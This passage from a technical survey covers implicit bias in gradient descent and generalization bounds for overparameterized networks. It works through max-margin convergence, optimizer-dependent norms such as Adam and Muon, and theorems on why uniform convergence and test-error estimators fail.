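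Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps of gradient descent with a small constant step size,

w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder,

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder grows at most like ln ln t, and for almost every data set it stays bounded. The direction of w therefore converges to that of ŵ, which has the largest margin among all vectors of the same length. As Zhao notes, the maximum margin plays the role in classification that the minimum norm plays in regression.

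The exponential tail of the loss causes this. Each example pulls w towards its correct side with a weight of about e^(−m), where m is the example's margin. If two examples have margins of 10 and 12, the first pulls about 7 times as hard. Once w has doubled in length, the margins are 20 and 24, and the first pulls about 55 times as hard. In the end only the examples with the smallest margins matter, and w becomes a combination of those. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that the result fails for losses with heavy enough tails.

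Gradient descent converges to the best direction very slowly. The loss falls like 1/t, but the distance to that direction shrinks only like 1/ln t, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why training can still improve a classifier long after the training error has reached zero. Nacson and colleagues improved the margin's convergence rate to ln(t)/√t by taking larger steps as the gradient shrinks.

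For linear classifiers, this completes the argument that theorists wanted for deep networks. The margin bound's complexity term is 2BR/(γ√n), where R limits the norm of the weights, and the maximum-margin direction makes R/γ as small as it can be without counting any training example as partly wrong. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses this argument to explain how a linear classifier with more weights than examples can generalize. If the labels are random, even the largest margin tends to be small, so the bound is correctly large.

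### Deep networks reach a stationary point

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the margin result to such networks. They divide the smallest training margin by ‖θ‖^L, where ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean norm of all the weights together, and approximate this ratio by

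ln(1/loss) / ‖θ‖^L.

Once the training loss is low enough that the network classifies every example correctly, this smoothed margin never decreases. The proof splits the motion of the weights into a part that lengthens θ and a part that changes its direction. Lengthening θ never reduces the smoothed margin, and any change in direction increases it. For ReLU networks, the theorem covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For gradient descent with ordinary steps, it requires smoother activation functions.

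The ratio is closely related to the normalized margin in the bound of Golowich and colleagues, which divides by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. Under gradient flow, the squared Frobenius norms of all layers grow at the same rate, so the norms become nearly equal as they go to infinity. The product is then close to (‖θ‖/√L)^L, and the two ratios differ only by a factor that depends on L. Longer training therefore tends to lower the bound, but slowly. In Lyu and Li's experiment with a convolutional network on MNIST, the normalized margin was only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 passes through the data with a constant learning rate. With a learning rate that grew as the loss fell, it reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³ by the time the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

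A rising margin need not approach the largest possible one. Lyu and Li prove that θ can settle only in the direction of a stationary point of this problem:

minimize ½‖θ‖² while giving every training example a margin of at least 1.

Stationary means that θ satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equivalent of a zero gradient for a problem with constraints. For a deep network, unlike a linear predictor, points other than the best solution can satisfy them.

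Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give an example with two training inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labeled +1, and a ReLU network with two hidden units. Suppose one unit starts active on both inputs, with a positive outgoing weight, and the other starts active on neither. The inactive unit has no gradient and never changes, so the active unit must fit both inputs, which point in nearly opposite directions. In the limit, rescaled so that the network outputs 1 on both inputs, the active unit has incoming weights (0, 2) and outgoing weight 2, and the squared weights sum to 8. If each unit fit one input instead, a sum of about 3.88 would be enough to produce the same outputs, so gradient flow reaches less than half the best normalized margin.

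The solution gradient descent finds isn't even a local optimum, because using the idle unit slightly would lower the norm. If the weights start with random directions and signs, this happens in only about 0.6% of runs. But the loss of margin can be arbitrarily large. For the inputs (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), the two sums are 200 and about 4.

Vardi and colleagues also found that fully connected linear networks of any depth do reach the largest margin. Two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights reach at least a local optimum if every hidden unit receives a nonzero input on every training example. With shared weights, as in convolutional layers, this condition does not guarantee even a local optimum.

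We can still measure a trained network's margin and put it into a bound, but the theorem doesn't give us a lower limit on that margin before we train the network. The theorem also applies to one training set at a time, so it is consistent with Nagarajan and Kolter's finding that norms grow with sample size.

### The same functions with a different norm

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) isolated the effect of architecture by removing the activation functions. Without activations, a network computes a linear function β·x however many layers it has. Fully connected and convolutional versions can both compute every linear function, so they differ only in how the weights produce β.

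Gradient descent on separable data still favors a small Euclidean norm of the weights. The resulting preference among functions depends on how small that norm can be for weights that produce each coefficient vector β. Consider a two-layer network that multiplies each input coordinate by a weight u and then by a weight v, and sums the results. The smallest u² + v² that gives a coefficient βₖ = uv is 2|βₖ|, reached when both weights have size √|βₖ|. The smallest squared norm for the whole network is therefore twice the sum of the |βₖ|, or twice the L1 norm of β. The L1 norm favors sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are zero. With L layers, the smallest squared norm is L times the sum of |βₖ|^(2/L), which favors sparsity more strongly as L grows.

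A vector's Fourier coefficients describe how much of each frequency it contains, and convolving two vectors likewise multiplies these coefficients one frequency at a time. A linear convolutional network therefore has the same cost as the network above, with Fourier coefficients in place of the βₖ. For a fully connected network, the cost is L‖β‖^(2/L), which ranks functions by their Euclidean norm at every depth.

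The table compares two choices of β, each with 100 coordinates and a Euclidean norm of 1. The constant vector has 0.1 in every coordinate and contains a single frequency. The spike has a 1 in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and contains all 100 frequencies equally.

| Linear network | Smallest sum of squared weights, constant vector | Smallest sum of squared weights, spike |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 layers | 2 | 2 |
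| Convolutional, 2 layers | 2 | 20 |
| Fully connected, 4 layers | 4 | 4 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers | 4 | 126 |

If both vectors classified the training data with the same margin, gradient descent would favor the constant one in the convolutional network and neither in the fully connected network.

Gunasekar and colleagues assume that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. They consider networks with a single output and filters as wide as the input, whereas practical networks use small filters. With more than two layers, they prove only that the convolutional network reaches a stationary point of the Fourier penalty. Vardi and colleagues show that a bad initialization can keep gradient descent from reaching the solution with the smallest norm. In the two-layer network with one u and one v per coordinate, take the input (1, 2) with label +1.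 Among the β that classify this input with a margin of at least 1, (0, ½) has the smallest L1 norm. But if both weights for the second coordinate start at zero, they stay there, and β ends up in the direction (1, 0).

### Changing the optimizer

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss most among all small steps of the same Euclidean length. Measuring length in another norm gives a different algorithm, called steepest descent in that norm. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) proves that when such an algorithm trains a homogeneous network, if the direction of the weights converges, the limit is the direction of a stationary point of the margin problem in the same norm.

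*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) uses an example small enough to solve by hand. A linear classifier has a 2 × 2 weight matrix with a and b on the diagonal. The only training example is a matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its score is 2a + b. All the methods start from zero.

| Norm that limits the step | Algorithm | Direction of (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
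| Euclidean (Frobenius) | Gradient descent | (2, 1) |
| Sum of absolute values | Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time | (1, 0) |
| Largest absolute value (max norm) | Sign descent, which moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by the same amount | (1, 1) |
| Spectral | Idealized Muon | (1, 1) |

These solutions disagree on new data. For an input with −2 and 3 on the diagonal, gradient descent's classifier gives a score proportional to −4 + 3 = −1, while the last two give −2 + 3 = 1.

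Adam resembles sign descent because it divides a running average of each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size, so weights with small and large gradients move by similar amounts. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that in linear classification Adam reaches the largest margin relative to the max norm. For suitable learning rates it does so in polynomial time, which is faster than gradient descent's logarithmic rate.

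That theorem leaves out a small constant ε that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. When the gradients become much smaller than ε, the denominator is practically constant, so Adam acts like gradient descent and ends up at the Euclidean maximum margin. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this takes. If the learning rate falls like 1/√t, the steps begin to resemble gradient descent after about (ln(1/ε))² steps, leaving out constants. For the common default of ε = 10⁻⁸, that is about 340 steps. But the classifier still nearly maximizes the max-norm margin at that point, because the weights are already large and the small steps that follow barely change their direction. To get within a fixed distance of the Euclidean optimum, Adam needs a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε, or exponentially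 if the learning rate falls like 1/t.

The batch size can also change which solution Adam reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam, even without ε, reaches the Euclidean maximum margin if each step uses a single example. Signum, which uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, reaches the max-norm solution for every batch size.

Muon, a newer optimizer popular for training large language models, treats each layer's gradient as a matrix. Its idealized form sets all the nonzero singular values of that matrix to 1. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved stationary-point results for both optimizers. Adam without ε favors a large margin relative to the max norm of the weights, and idealized Muon favors one relative to the largest spectral norm of any layer. The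 results assume smooth activation functions, a decaying learning rate, and weights that settle into a direction with a positive margin.

Gronich and Vardi also trained two-layer networks to distinguish even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images. Normalized gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, Adam and Signum the largest max-norm margins, and Muon the largest spectral margin. The same pattern held for ordinary ReLU networks, which the theorem doesn't cover without a further assumption.

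Muon's preference is relevant to the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, which contains the product of the layers' spectral norms. With L layers, that product is at most the largest spectral norm raised to the power L, so a margin that is large relative to this power limits the first factor of the bound. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) shows that adding weight decay to Muon amounts to constraining the spectral norm of each weight matrix. If the decay shrinks the weights at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times λ, a layer whose spectral norm starts below 1/λ stays below it. With λ = 0.1, however, this only limits the product over five layers to 100,000.

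Practical Muon only approximates the idealized version. It divides the gradient matrix by its Frobenius norm plus a constant of 10⁻⁷, then applies a polynomial to the singular values five times to bring them near 1. Wu and colleagues prove that in linear classification, practical Muon eventually reaches the Frobenius maximum margin, as gradient descent does. Near zero, each application of the polynomial multiplies a singular value by about 3.44, so five multiply it by about 485. Once the gradient's norm is far below 10⁻⁷/485, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, five applications are too few to bring the singular values near 1, and the step is proportional to the gradient.

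If we remove the constant but keep the five applications, the ratio a/b in the example lies between 5/9 and 3/4, whereas it is 2 for the Frobenius solution and 1 for the spectral solution.

These limits may have little relevance to networks that stop training long before their gradients become so small. Gronich and Vardi leave out Adam's constant because it is typically negligible throughout practical training. The dependence on the optimizer is already a problem for a bound. Two solutions with a million weights and the same max norm can differ by a factor of 1,000 in Euclidean norm, so a preference for a small max norm does not keep the Euclidean norm small. This fits the large changes in the path norm that Zhang and Louis saw between optimizers.

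### A matrix that drives every norm to infinity

In the cases above, the preference could still be written as a norm, even if the norm varied. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a case where it cannot. They studied matrix completion, in which the known entries of a matrix are the training data and the missing entries are the test data. Their matrix has the rows

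(w, 1) and (1, 0),

where the three numbers are known and w is missing.

If we train the four entries directly from zero with the squared loss, w has no gradient and stays at 0. This gives the smallest Frobenius, spectral and nuclear norms (the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values). Razin and Cohen instead train a product of two or more matrices, a linear network with several layers. Suriya Gunasekar and coauthors conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent on two such layers, with small steps and a start close to zero, finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

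This fails because a matrix that fits the data exactly has determinant w·0 − 1·1 = −1, whatever w is, and gradient flow cannot change the sign of the product's determinant. With two layers, each singular value changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so it can shrink towards zero but never reach it. A similar rule holds for more layers. The proof assumes the layers start balanced, which is nearly true for small random weights. If the determinant is positive at the start, the network can therefore never fit the data exactly.

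It can still come as close as we like. Suppose the errors on the three known entries are at most 0.01. The two entries near 1 are then at least 0.99, and the one near 0 is at most 0.01 in absolute value. For the determinant to be positive, w times the entry near 0 must exceed the product of the other two, which is at least 0.98. So w must be larger than about 98 in absolute value. If the errors are at most 0.0001, it must exceed about 9,998.

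As the loss goes to zero, the matrix entry w goes to infinity, and so does every norm of the matrix. Meanwhile, the matrix approaches rank 1. Its singular values are both 1 when w is 0, but about 98 and 0.01 when w is 98.

This is common under random initialization. If the entries of the initial matrices are random, independent and symmetric around zero, the determinant is positive with probability one half, because flipping the signs in one row flips the sign of the determinant without making the matrix any less likely. Starting closer to zero does not change this probability.

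To cover a case where the solution is finite, Razin and Cohen also replaced the known 0 with a small number. If that number is 0.01, an exact fit has the determinant 0.01w − 1. Starting with a positive determinant then forces w to be at least 100. The Frobenius norm is therefore at least 100, although another exact fit has a norm of 1.41. At w = 100, the matrix has rank 1, so if the data came from a rank-1 matrix, the large-norm solution would give the correct missing entry, unlike the small-norm one.

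### A single ReLU unit

The matrix example has no activation functions. In a 2021 paper, Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir studied a single unit that computes ReLU(w·x), trained with the squared loss. They proved that no function of the weights, norm or otherwise, is always smallest at the solution that gradient flow reaches, except for functions that do not distinguish between solutions.

One reason is that the outcome depends on the path gradient descent takes. An example with target 0 affects the weights only while the unit is active on it. If the unit later becomes inactive on that example, the weights keep the earlier changes.

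Vardi and Shamir also showed that the Euclidean norm still approximately describes gradient descent's preference. Let w* be any weights that fit the data exactly. On each example where the unit is active, a small gradient step never moves w away from w*. If the target y is positive, then w*·x = y, and the step moves w·x towards w*·x. If the target is 0, then w*·x is at most 0, and the step lowers w·x towards it. The distance from w to w* therefore never grows. Since w starts near zero, that distance is initially about ‖w*‖, so the final w has a norm of at most about 2‖w*‖.

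A factor of 2 is harmless in a generalization bound, so the impossibility of an exact formula matters much less here than in the matrix example, where the norm can exceed the smallest possible norm by an arbitrarily large factor.

### Low rank

Razin and Cohen suggest that training may favor low rank rather than a small norm. In their experiments, gradient descent also tended to find low-rank solutions when learning tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions) as sums of simple parts. Learning a tensor this way corresponds to training a certain kind of nonlinear network.

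A preference for low rank would mean that a bound could count fewer free parameters. In the rank-based bound of Ledent and colleagues, the large entry in a network like Razin and Cohen's would also increase the bound only a little, because the bound's dependence on the norms can be purely logarithmic.

There is no proof that ordinary training lowers the rank of nonlinear networks. In 2022, Nadav Timor, Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir showed that gradient flow on small ReLU networks can fail to find low-rank solutions even approximately, although sufficiently deep networks are biased toward them in some settings. Even if training did lower the rank, Ledent and colleagues' bound could still be vacuous, as it was in the five-layer calculation with rank 10.

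### Flat minima

Many researchers have suspected that gradient descent with random batches tends to reach flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones.

Laurent Dinh and coauthors objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017) that rescaling can make a flat minimum sharp without changing the function. For example, the network v·ReLU(ux), trained on the single input x = 1 with target 1, has loss ½(uv − 1)² near an exact fit, and its largest curvature at the fit is u² + v². That curvature is 2 at u = v = 1 but about 10,000 at u = 100 and v = 0.01, even though both networks compute ReLU(x). Because the curvature here equals the squared Euclidean norm of the weights, the flattest fit is also the one with the smallest norm.

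Measuring changes relative to the size of each weight avoids this objection. If we change u by 1% and v by 1%, the loss rises by the same amount in both networks. This relative sharpness did best among the measures in the table from Jiang and colleagues' experiment. Later, *A Modern Look at the Relationship Between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), by Maksym Andriushchenko and coauthors, examined larger and more varied networks, including transformers, and found that such measures did not correlate well with generalization. The measures varied with training settings such as the learning rate, which could help or hurt generalization depending on the setup.

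Flatness would help a PAC-Bayes bound because the weights could tolerate more noise, but the bound also depends on how far the weights are from the center of the prior, which flatness does not limit. Relative sharpness lost its advantage when Jiang and colleagues put it into a complete bound.

### Networks drawn at random

Perhaps gradient descent needs no special preference for solutions that generalize, because most networks that fit the training data do. Ping-yeh Chiang and coauthors tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). One of their methods drew random weights repeatedly until the network classified every training example correctly. In the small experiments where this was feasible, the resulting networks had similar test accuracy to networks trained with SGD.

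The method quickly becomes impractical as the number of examples grows. If a random network has an independent one-half chance of labeling each two-class example correctly, finding one that fits 16 examples takes about 65,000 draws on average, and finding one that fits 50 takes about 10¹⁵. The experiments therefore cannot show what happens with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10.

A short calculation shows why such networks can generalize. Suppose that a fraction p of all random draws gives a network that labels every possible input correctly. All of these fit any training set. A network with a test error above ε fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). Among the networks that fit, the share with an error above ε is therefore at most e^(−εn)/p on average over training sets. Setting this equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ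 over both the training set and the draw,

test error ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/n.

Even if p is 10⁻²⁰⁰, the bound for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01 is about 0.009. The number of weights and their norms do not appear in it.

The calculation needs a lower limit on p to be useful. Gon Buzaglo and coauthors supplied one in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) for the case where a narrow network, called the teacher, labels the data. A wide network can imitate the teacher in a great many ways, using a few of its units while the others have no effect. The number of examples needed is then roughly proportional to the number of weights in the teacher, not in the wide network.

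Nobody knows how narrow a teacher for natural images could be. The result also applies to random draws, not gradient descent, which may reach some fitting networks much more often than others. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein compared the two in 2024, again with small training sets. Making networks wider improved generalization under SGD but not for random draws, so the optimizer contributed in that case. Making them deeper hurt both similarly, which suggests the architecture was responsible. Applying the calculation to SGD would require knowing how often SGD finds each function, and even that might not give a tight bound.

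## Could any bound of this kind be tight for an overparameterized network?

Nagarajan and Kolter proved that uniform convergence can fail even when the class contains only the functions that training finds on typical data, all of which generalize well. Other theorists showed that uniform convergence still works for some linear models if it only has to cover functions that fit the training data. More recent theorems show that when a model is overparameterized, no method of estimating test error from the training set and the learned function can be accurate for all algorithms and all sources of data.

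### Reversing the noise

Nagarajan and Kolter's proof uses a linear classifier. Each input has a small signal that depends on its class, and many coordinates of random noise. Take 100 training examples, each with a label y of +1 or −1. The signal is a single coordinate equal to 0.0707y. The noise fills another million coordinates, each an independent Gaussian number with variance 1/1,000,000, so the noise part of an input has a norm very close to 1. (The original constants differ, but the argument is the same.)

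Training starts from zero and takes one gradient step that raises y times the score on every example. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become

w = y₁x₁ + … + y₁₀₀x₁₀₀.

The classifier labels an input correctly if y times the score is positive. The signal contributes 100 · 0.0707² = 0.5 to this product for every input, training or new. The noise contributes through the dot products between the input's noise and the noise of each training example. For two different inputs this dot product is about ±0.001, and 100 of them add up to about ±0.01. For a training example, the sum also includes the dot product of its noise with itself, which is 1.

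| Input | From the signal | From the noise | y times the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 0.5 | about 1 | about 1.5 |
| New example | 0.5 | about ±0.01 | 0.5 ± 0.01 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 0.5 | about −1 | about −0.5 |

The classifier makes no errors on its training set and practically none on new data, because an error there would require a deviation 50 times the usual size. But if we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and leave the signals and labels unchanged, the same classifier gets all 100 examples wrong.

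The reversed set is exactly as likely as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a fraction δ of training sets, but these must be the same sets for every function in the class. With δ = 1/4, a random training set and its reversed copy each have at most a one in four chance of being among them, so the bound holds on both at least half the time. The function trained on the original set has a test error near 0 but an error of 1 on the reversed set. A two-sided bound, which limits the difference between the two errors in both directions, must therefore be close to 1.

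By the theorem, for any small ε and enough noise coordinates, the actual generalization gap is at most ε, while every two-sided uniform bound is at least 1 − ε. This holds even if the class contains only the functions training picks on typical data, so knowing more about implicit regularization cannot tighten the bound here. The result also covers bounds that give each function its own value, as norm-based bounds do. In this example, the norm of w is about 12.2 and the margin is 1.5, so the complexity term for linear predictors is 2 · 12.2/(1.5 · √100), or about 1.6.

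The example works only if the signal is weak. With 300 training examples and no other change, the signal would contribute 1.5, and a reversed example would get a score of about +0.5 times its label, which has the correct sign. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore weaken the signal in proportion to 1/√n as the training set size n grows. This means their theorem describes a different problem for each sample size, whereas people who collect more data usually draw it from the same source.

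### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter also ran an experiment with a fixed data distribution. The inputs have 1,000 coordinates, and each class is spread evenly over a sphere centered on the origin, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units by SGD on 4,096 to 65,536 examples, with the same stopping rule as in their MNIST experiment. The test error fell roughly as 1/√n.

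They built a bad set by moving every training point straight across to the other sphere and switching its label. The new set has the same distribution as the original, since both are uniform over the spheres. The trained network misclassified every point in the new set, even when the set had about 60,000 points. The rest of the argument is the same as for the linear classifier, so two-sided uniform convergence fails here too. They measured this failure on trained networks but did not prove that training must find such a network.

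Plots of the decision boundary suggest a reason. Near a training point, the boundary bulges out so far that the nearest point on the other sphere, only 0.1 away, gets the same label. Two random points in 1,000 dimensions are usually about 1.4 or more apart, so a new point almost never lands in one of these bulges. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds functions that generalize because they are simple on a large scale, but that also have small irregularities around the training data, which make uniform convergence fail. They note that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

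Both bad sets involve a function with a low test error and a high error on some sample. A guarantee only has to rule out the opposite case, a low training error with a high test error. Bartlett and Long (2020) object in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that the theorem concerns the wrong direction, since it shows that uniform convergence cannot prove that a classifier is bad.

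Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not cover one-sided bounds, but argue that existing techniques bound both directions. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which people usually state for one direction, are nearly vacuous in their examples. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, point out that a good one-sided bound always exists for an algorithm that generalizes well, because we can choose a class in which every function has a low test error. But to know this about the class, we must already have proved that the algorithm generalizes.

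### A substitute predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a substitute for the learned function. For any substitute Q, the generalization gap of the learned function is the sum of

- its test error minus the test error of Q,
- the generalization gap of Q, and
- the training error of Q minus its own training error.

A good substitute for the learned function has nearly the same errors but depends less on the details of the training set, so uniform convergence can bound its generalization gap.

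In one of their examples, the inputs are strings of bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is wrong only on the strings made by flipping every bit of a training input. With strings of 100 bits and 1,000 training examples, it is wrong on at most 1,000 of about 10³⁰ possible inputs. But the set of flipped examples is as likely to be drawn as the training set, and the classifier gets every example in it wrong, so two-sided uniform convergence fails.

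Negrea and colleagues build a substitute by replacing the first k bits of every training input with random bits and training again. The substitute errs on the opposite of an original training input only if the random bits match the ones they replaced, which has probability about 2⁻ᵏ. On new data, it is on average exactly as accurate as the original classifier. The resulting bound on the original classifier's gap is about 0.014 for k = 20 and 0.000013 for k = 30.

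The substitute is a proof device that we may not be able to construct. For linear regression, Negrea and colleagues use the predictor that training would have found if the labels had no noise. Nobody can compute that predictor from noisy data. They do not construct a substitute for a trained deep network.

### Covering only the functions that fit

Their regression example is a case of benign overfitting, in which a predictor fits noisy training labels exactly but still predicts new ones almost as well as possible. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro study a simple version. Each label is determined by a few features plus random noise with variance σ². The inputs also have a huge number of tiny junk features, whose total squared norm is about λ. As with the noise coordinates of the linear classifier, the junk parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular. The minimum-norm predictor can therefore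 use the junk part of each training input to fit the noise in its label, with almost no effect on predictions for new inputs. If λ grows more slowly than the number of examples, the mean squared error on new data approaches σ², the lowest possible value.

Two-sided uniform convergence also fails here when we reverse the junk features. For simplicity, suppose the labels are pure noise. We keep the labels, reverse the sign of every junk feature, and train on the result. The new predictor outputs −y on an original example with label y, so it is off by 2y, and its mean squared error on the original set is about 4σ². Its error on new data is about σ². Every two-sided uniform bound must therefore be at least 3σ², but the bound would have to approach σ² to show that the minimum-norm predictor is nearly optimal. If the class contains every predictor whose norm is no larger than that of the minimum-norm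 predictor, the largest gap between training and test error goes to infinity as n grows.

However, the predictor trained on reversed data does not fit the original data, so Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro exclude it by requiring uniform convergence only for predictors with zero training error and a limited norm. Learning theorists have used this weaker requirement for noiseless data at least since Leslie Valiant's founding work of 1984. If the norm is at most α times the smallest norm that fits the data, the largest error on new data approaches α²σ². A predictor whose norm is 10% above the minimum thus has an error of at most about 1.21σ². Both conditions are needed, because some low-norm predictors have large gaps and some predictors with zero training error have huge norms.

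Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended this to linear regression with any Gaussian inputs. With high probability, every predictor that fits the training data exactly and has a norm of at most R satisfies

mean squared error on new data ≤ (1 + a small term) · R² · E‖x‖²/n,

where E‖x‖² is the average squared norm of an input, and R is at least the norm of the true weights. The leading term is the square of BR/√n, the Rademacher bound for linear predictors, with the average squared input norm in place of B².

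Suppose there are 10,000 examples, the junk features have a total squared norm of 100, and the noise variance is 1. If we ignore the few useful features, the smallest squared norm of a predictor that fits the data is about 1 · 10,000/100 = 100. The bound is then 100 · 100/10,000 = 1. This equals the noise variance, which is the lowest error any predictor can achieve, so a norm-based bound can be tight for an overparameterized model that has fitted noise.

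A tight bound requires a leading constant of exactly 1. An earlier theorem gives a bound of the same form for more general data, but with a factor of up to 200,000 (log n)³. Koehler and colleagues see no reason why the sharp version should hold only for Gaussian inputs, but they leave other cases open, and their result does not cover networks with several layers. Unlike the substitute argument, it does cover predictors whose norm is somewhat above the minimum, which matters because training rarely finds the exact minimum outside linear regression.

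### Two sources that look the same

Bartlett and Long proved a negative result for the same minimum-norm predictor. They consider any bound on its excess error, the amount by which its error exceeds the lowest possible error. The bound may depend only on the learned function, the number of examples and δ. It must hold for a broad set of distributions and must not get much worse when the amount of data doubles. For some ordinary-looking distributions with Gaussian inputs, the excess error is at most on the order of 1/√n, but for most sample sizes the bound stays above a fixed constant at least half the time. Unlike Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem, this result concerns guarantees of good predictions, and it applies whether or not the bound's proof uses uniform convergence.

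The argument compares two sources of data. In the first, inputs come from a continuous distribution, so a new input never repeats a training input. In the second, a long list of inputs is drawn once from that distribution, and all data are then sampled from the list. If the list has 20,000 inputs and the training set has 10,000 examples, about 30% of the listed inputs occur exactly once in the training set. On each of these inputs, the predictor outputs the noisy training label, so its expected squared error on a fresh label is 2σ² instead of σ². The excess error is therefore at least about 0.3σ² under the second source, while it is close to zero under the first.

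Some listed inputs occur several times in the training set, but the minimum-norm predictor depends only on the average of their labels. Bartlett and Long adjust the noise of the continuous source to match, which makes the learned functions indistinguishable. A bound that depends only on the learned function must then be large enough to hold for data drawn from the list, even when the data came from the continuous source.

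Koehler and colleagues reply that the theorem covers only bounds that ignore the training error. The training error would distinguish the two sources, because when an input from the list occurs twice with different noisy labels, no function fits both and the error cannot be zero. Their own bound applies only when the training error is zero, and it assumes Gaussian inputs, which rules out the list.

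### Can anything estimate the test error?

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* examines whether the training set and the learned function contain enough information to estimate the test error. An estimator is any rule that maps these two to a number. A class of functions is estimable to accuracy ε if a single estimator comes within ε of the true test error, with high probability, for every algorithm that picks from the class and every distribution that some function in the class labels perfectly. If a class is not estimable, no bound computed from the training set and the learned function, however it is derived, can be tight for all these algorithms and distributions.

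The main theorem concerns a class with a large VC dimension d and a training set of n examples, where n is at most d/2. No estimator can guarantee an accuracy better than about (d − n)/(4d), which is 1/8 when n = d/2. Any estimator with a better stated accuracy fails about half the time or more for some combination of algorithm and distribution.

For the proof, take d points that the class can label in every possible way, and choose the true labeling at random. With d = 1,000 and n = 500, the training set leaves at least 500 points unseen. Now compare two algorithms:

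- One returns the true labeling, because it happens to prefer that function whenever it fits the data. Its test error is 0.
- The other picks at random among all the functions that fit the training set. It gets about half of the unseen points wrong, so its test error is about 0.25 or more.

The estimator cannot distinguish these cases because in both it receives a training set and a function that fits it, and every fitting function is equally likely given the training set. Its best estimate is the midpoint of the two errors, which is off by at least about 0.125 in both cases.

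Large networks easily meet the condition on n. For images of CIFAR10's size, the two-layer network that Zhang and colleagues constructed needs only 203,072 weights to have a VC dimension of at least 100,000, twice the number of CIFAR10 training images.

The theorem does not show that any particular bound is loose on any particular task, because its proof averages over all labelings of the d points. Almost all of these labelings look random, so no algorithm could learn them. Someone who cares only about photographs with sensible labels may not mind that a bound is loose for other labelings. The paper acknowledges this objection and the disagreement about which published bounds the theorem covers. According to the paper, the theorem covers bounds based on spectral, Frobenius and path norms when they are applied to large networks. Such bounds usually come with no restriction on the data, so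 they must be large enough for the labelings on which the algorithm fails, including those that cannot be distinguished from the rest using the training set and the network. Li and Xu's pointwise dimension bound is different when combined with their condition on the features of new data, because that condition restricts the distribution.

### When the estimator knows the algorithm

The proof relied on the estimator having no information about which of two algorithms produced the function. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* proves that providing this information still leads to a trade-off. Suppose an algorithm learns some functions in a class well but not others, and training sets labeled by the functions it learns often look like training sets labeled by those it does not. Then no estimator can reliably distinguish the algorithm's successes from its failures, even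 with a complete description of the algorithm.

One example is the parity function, which returns 1 if an odd number of bits in a fixed subset of the input are 1. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that returns a parity function has a test error of either 0 or 1/2.

Suppose the inputs have 11 random bits, there are ten training examples, and the learner prefers parity functions that ignore the last bit. Each example gives one equation about which bits matter. Ignoring the last bit leaves ten equations in ten unknowns, which have exactly one solution with probability about 0.29, whatever the labels are. In that case, the learner returns this solution, but exactly one function that uses the last bit also fits the data. If the true function was chosen at random from all parity functions, it is equally likely to be either of these two. The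 learner's test error is therefore 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, and any estimate is at least 1/4 away from one of those values. So any estimator is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 0.29/2, or about 0.14.

Ten more examples would almost settle the question, because a function with an error of 1/2 gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024. The theorem covers only estimators that use the learner's training data, so it does not rule out using a held-out set.

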